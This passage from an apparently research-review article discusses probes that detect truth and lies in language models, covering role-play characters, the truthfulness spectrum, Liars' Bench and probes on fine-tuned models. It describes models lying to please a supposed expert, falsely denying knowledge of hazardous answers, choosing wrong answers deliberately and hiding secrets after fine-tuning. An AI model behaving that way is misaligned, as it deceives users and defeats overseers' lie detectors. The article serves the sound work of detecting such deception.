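The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are expected, since its training data separate truth from both by design. Its results with the 15 characters are more informative, because its training data included no role-play. Its average AUROC under the characters' prompts was at least 0.900 in all three models.

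The probes did worst on fictional characters. On Llama, they scored about 0.89 on the wizard and on a citizen of Star Trek's Federation under the shared prompt, and on Gemma 3 the wizard's score fell to 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. The questions may also be ambiguous. One of the Federation citizen's questions is whether people have founded a permanent colony in another star system. "Yes" is false in reality but true in Star Trek, and given the prompt, the model could reasonably take the question to be about Star Trek.

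This dataset can't separate truth from default belief, because it leaves out the assistant's mistakes. It also can't rule out that a probe tracks popular belief, since most people agree with the assistant that the Earth is round and that the Moon landing happened. One way to separate truth from both kinds of belief would be to include a specialist character who corrects a misconception that the assistant repeats. A probe for truth should then classify the correction as true, while a probe for default belief should classify the misconception as true.

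### Five types of truth and two kinds of lie

If training data leave several properties tangled together, more varied data might separate them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with five types of truth:

- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100 °C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
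- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical: judgements about whether an action is wrong.

On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes were close to chance (AUROCs of about 0.55) on two further datasets, one containing lies that please the user and the other reversing what the user expects from an honest speaker.

To collect lies that please the user, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question twice, first on its own and then with a message from a supposed expert, such as a physics professor, who favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. In the honest examples, the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

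The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe that only detected agreement would perform at chance. A probe that correctly tracked the model's current belief would also perform at chance if the expert had changed the model's mind. The same difficulty arises with the professor in Canavan and colleagues' maths problems. When Ying and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, the results changed little. This filter ensures that the new answers were wrong, but the model may still have been sincerely persuaded of them.

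In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies. With those labels, a probe that tracks literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracks whether a statement meets the user's expectations should have an AUROC near 1. The observed AUROC was about 0.55, which fits neither prediction.

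Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the datasets together, including both kinds of lie. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single one. They conclude that a model has some truth directions that apply very broadly and others that apply to only one type of truth, which they call the truthfulness spectrum. They also conclude that training on one type may miss the broad directions.

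The combined probe has learned to mark a true statement as a lie when the prompt asks for dishonesty, so it does not track literal truth. Von Klinski and colleagues instead label the correct answer as true even when the instruction demands a false one. Someone who wants to know whether a claim is correct needs their labels. Training on more varied data helps only if the labels are consistent about what the probe should track. Ying and colleagues warn that a probe trained this broadly may still miss new kinds of lie.

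To predict which probes would transfer, they compared each probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the target data, using

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how their numbers vary together. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

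The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect there, another whose scores closely match it will also do well, so the 98% is less surprising than it looks. The formula also requires labels for the target data. But the comparison shows how misleading an ordinary angle can be. Cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including definitional and empirical truth, even though a probe trained on the first had an AUROC of 0.99 on the second. This is another reason not to infer much from the right angle between Sturgeon and colleagues' two directions.

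### Lies in the same words as honest answers

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests whether probes transfer to many kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of these datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, here with a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

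The hardest dataset consists mostly of denials, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it does. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at a deeper layer and got 0.936. Their probe scored the lies higher than most honest answers in the dataset, but all 139 lies still fell below the benchmark's threshold, which was set on other text.

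Even the score of 0.936 is due in large part to wording. Nearly all the lies deny knowledge and few of the honest answers do, so checking for a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." On these, they tested the direction from the model's average activation when playing honest characters to its average when playing deceptive ones. The direction's AUROC was 0.721, lower than the best 2.5% of random directions, which scored above 0.733.

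They then built a direction from data in which the same denial followed both questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. This direction had an AUROC of 0.793 on the identical denials. It beat the random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. It may still be detecting the kind of question rather than the model's knowledge, since a text classifier could tell the two sets of training questions apart 95% of the time.

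Some of the poor results on Liars' Bench may come from incorrect labels. Cooney ran an automated check on Llama's answers in another Liars' Bench dataset, where models choose wrong answers to hazardous questions. The results conflicted with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers.

Cooney also found that training on prompted lies may not prepare a probe for a model that has learned to lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.65 on models fine-tuned to hide something, even though Cooney trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. For one of the secrets, the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt told the original model to hide it, so fine-tuning, rather than the type of lie, seems to have caused the drop for that secret. Von Klinski and colleagues created all of their characters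 with prompts, so they did not test their probe on models fine-tuned to lie. They also used only single exchanges, and suggest testing probes next on models that drift into a character over a long conversation.
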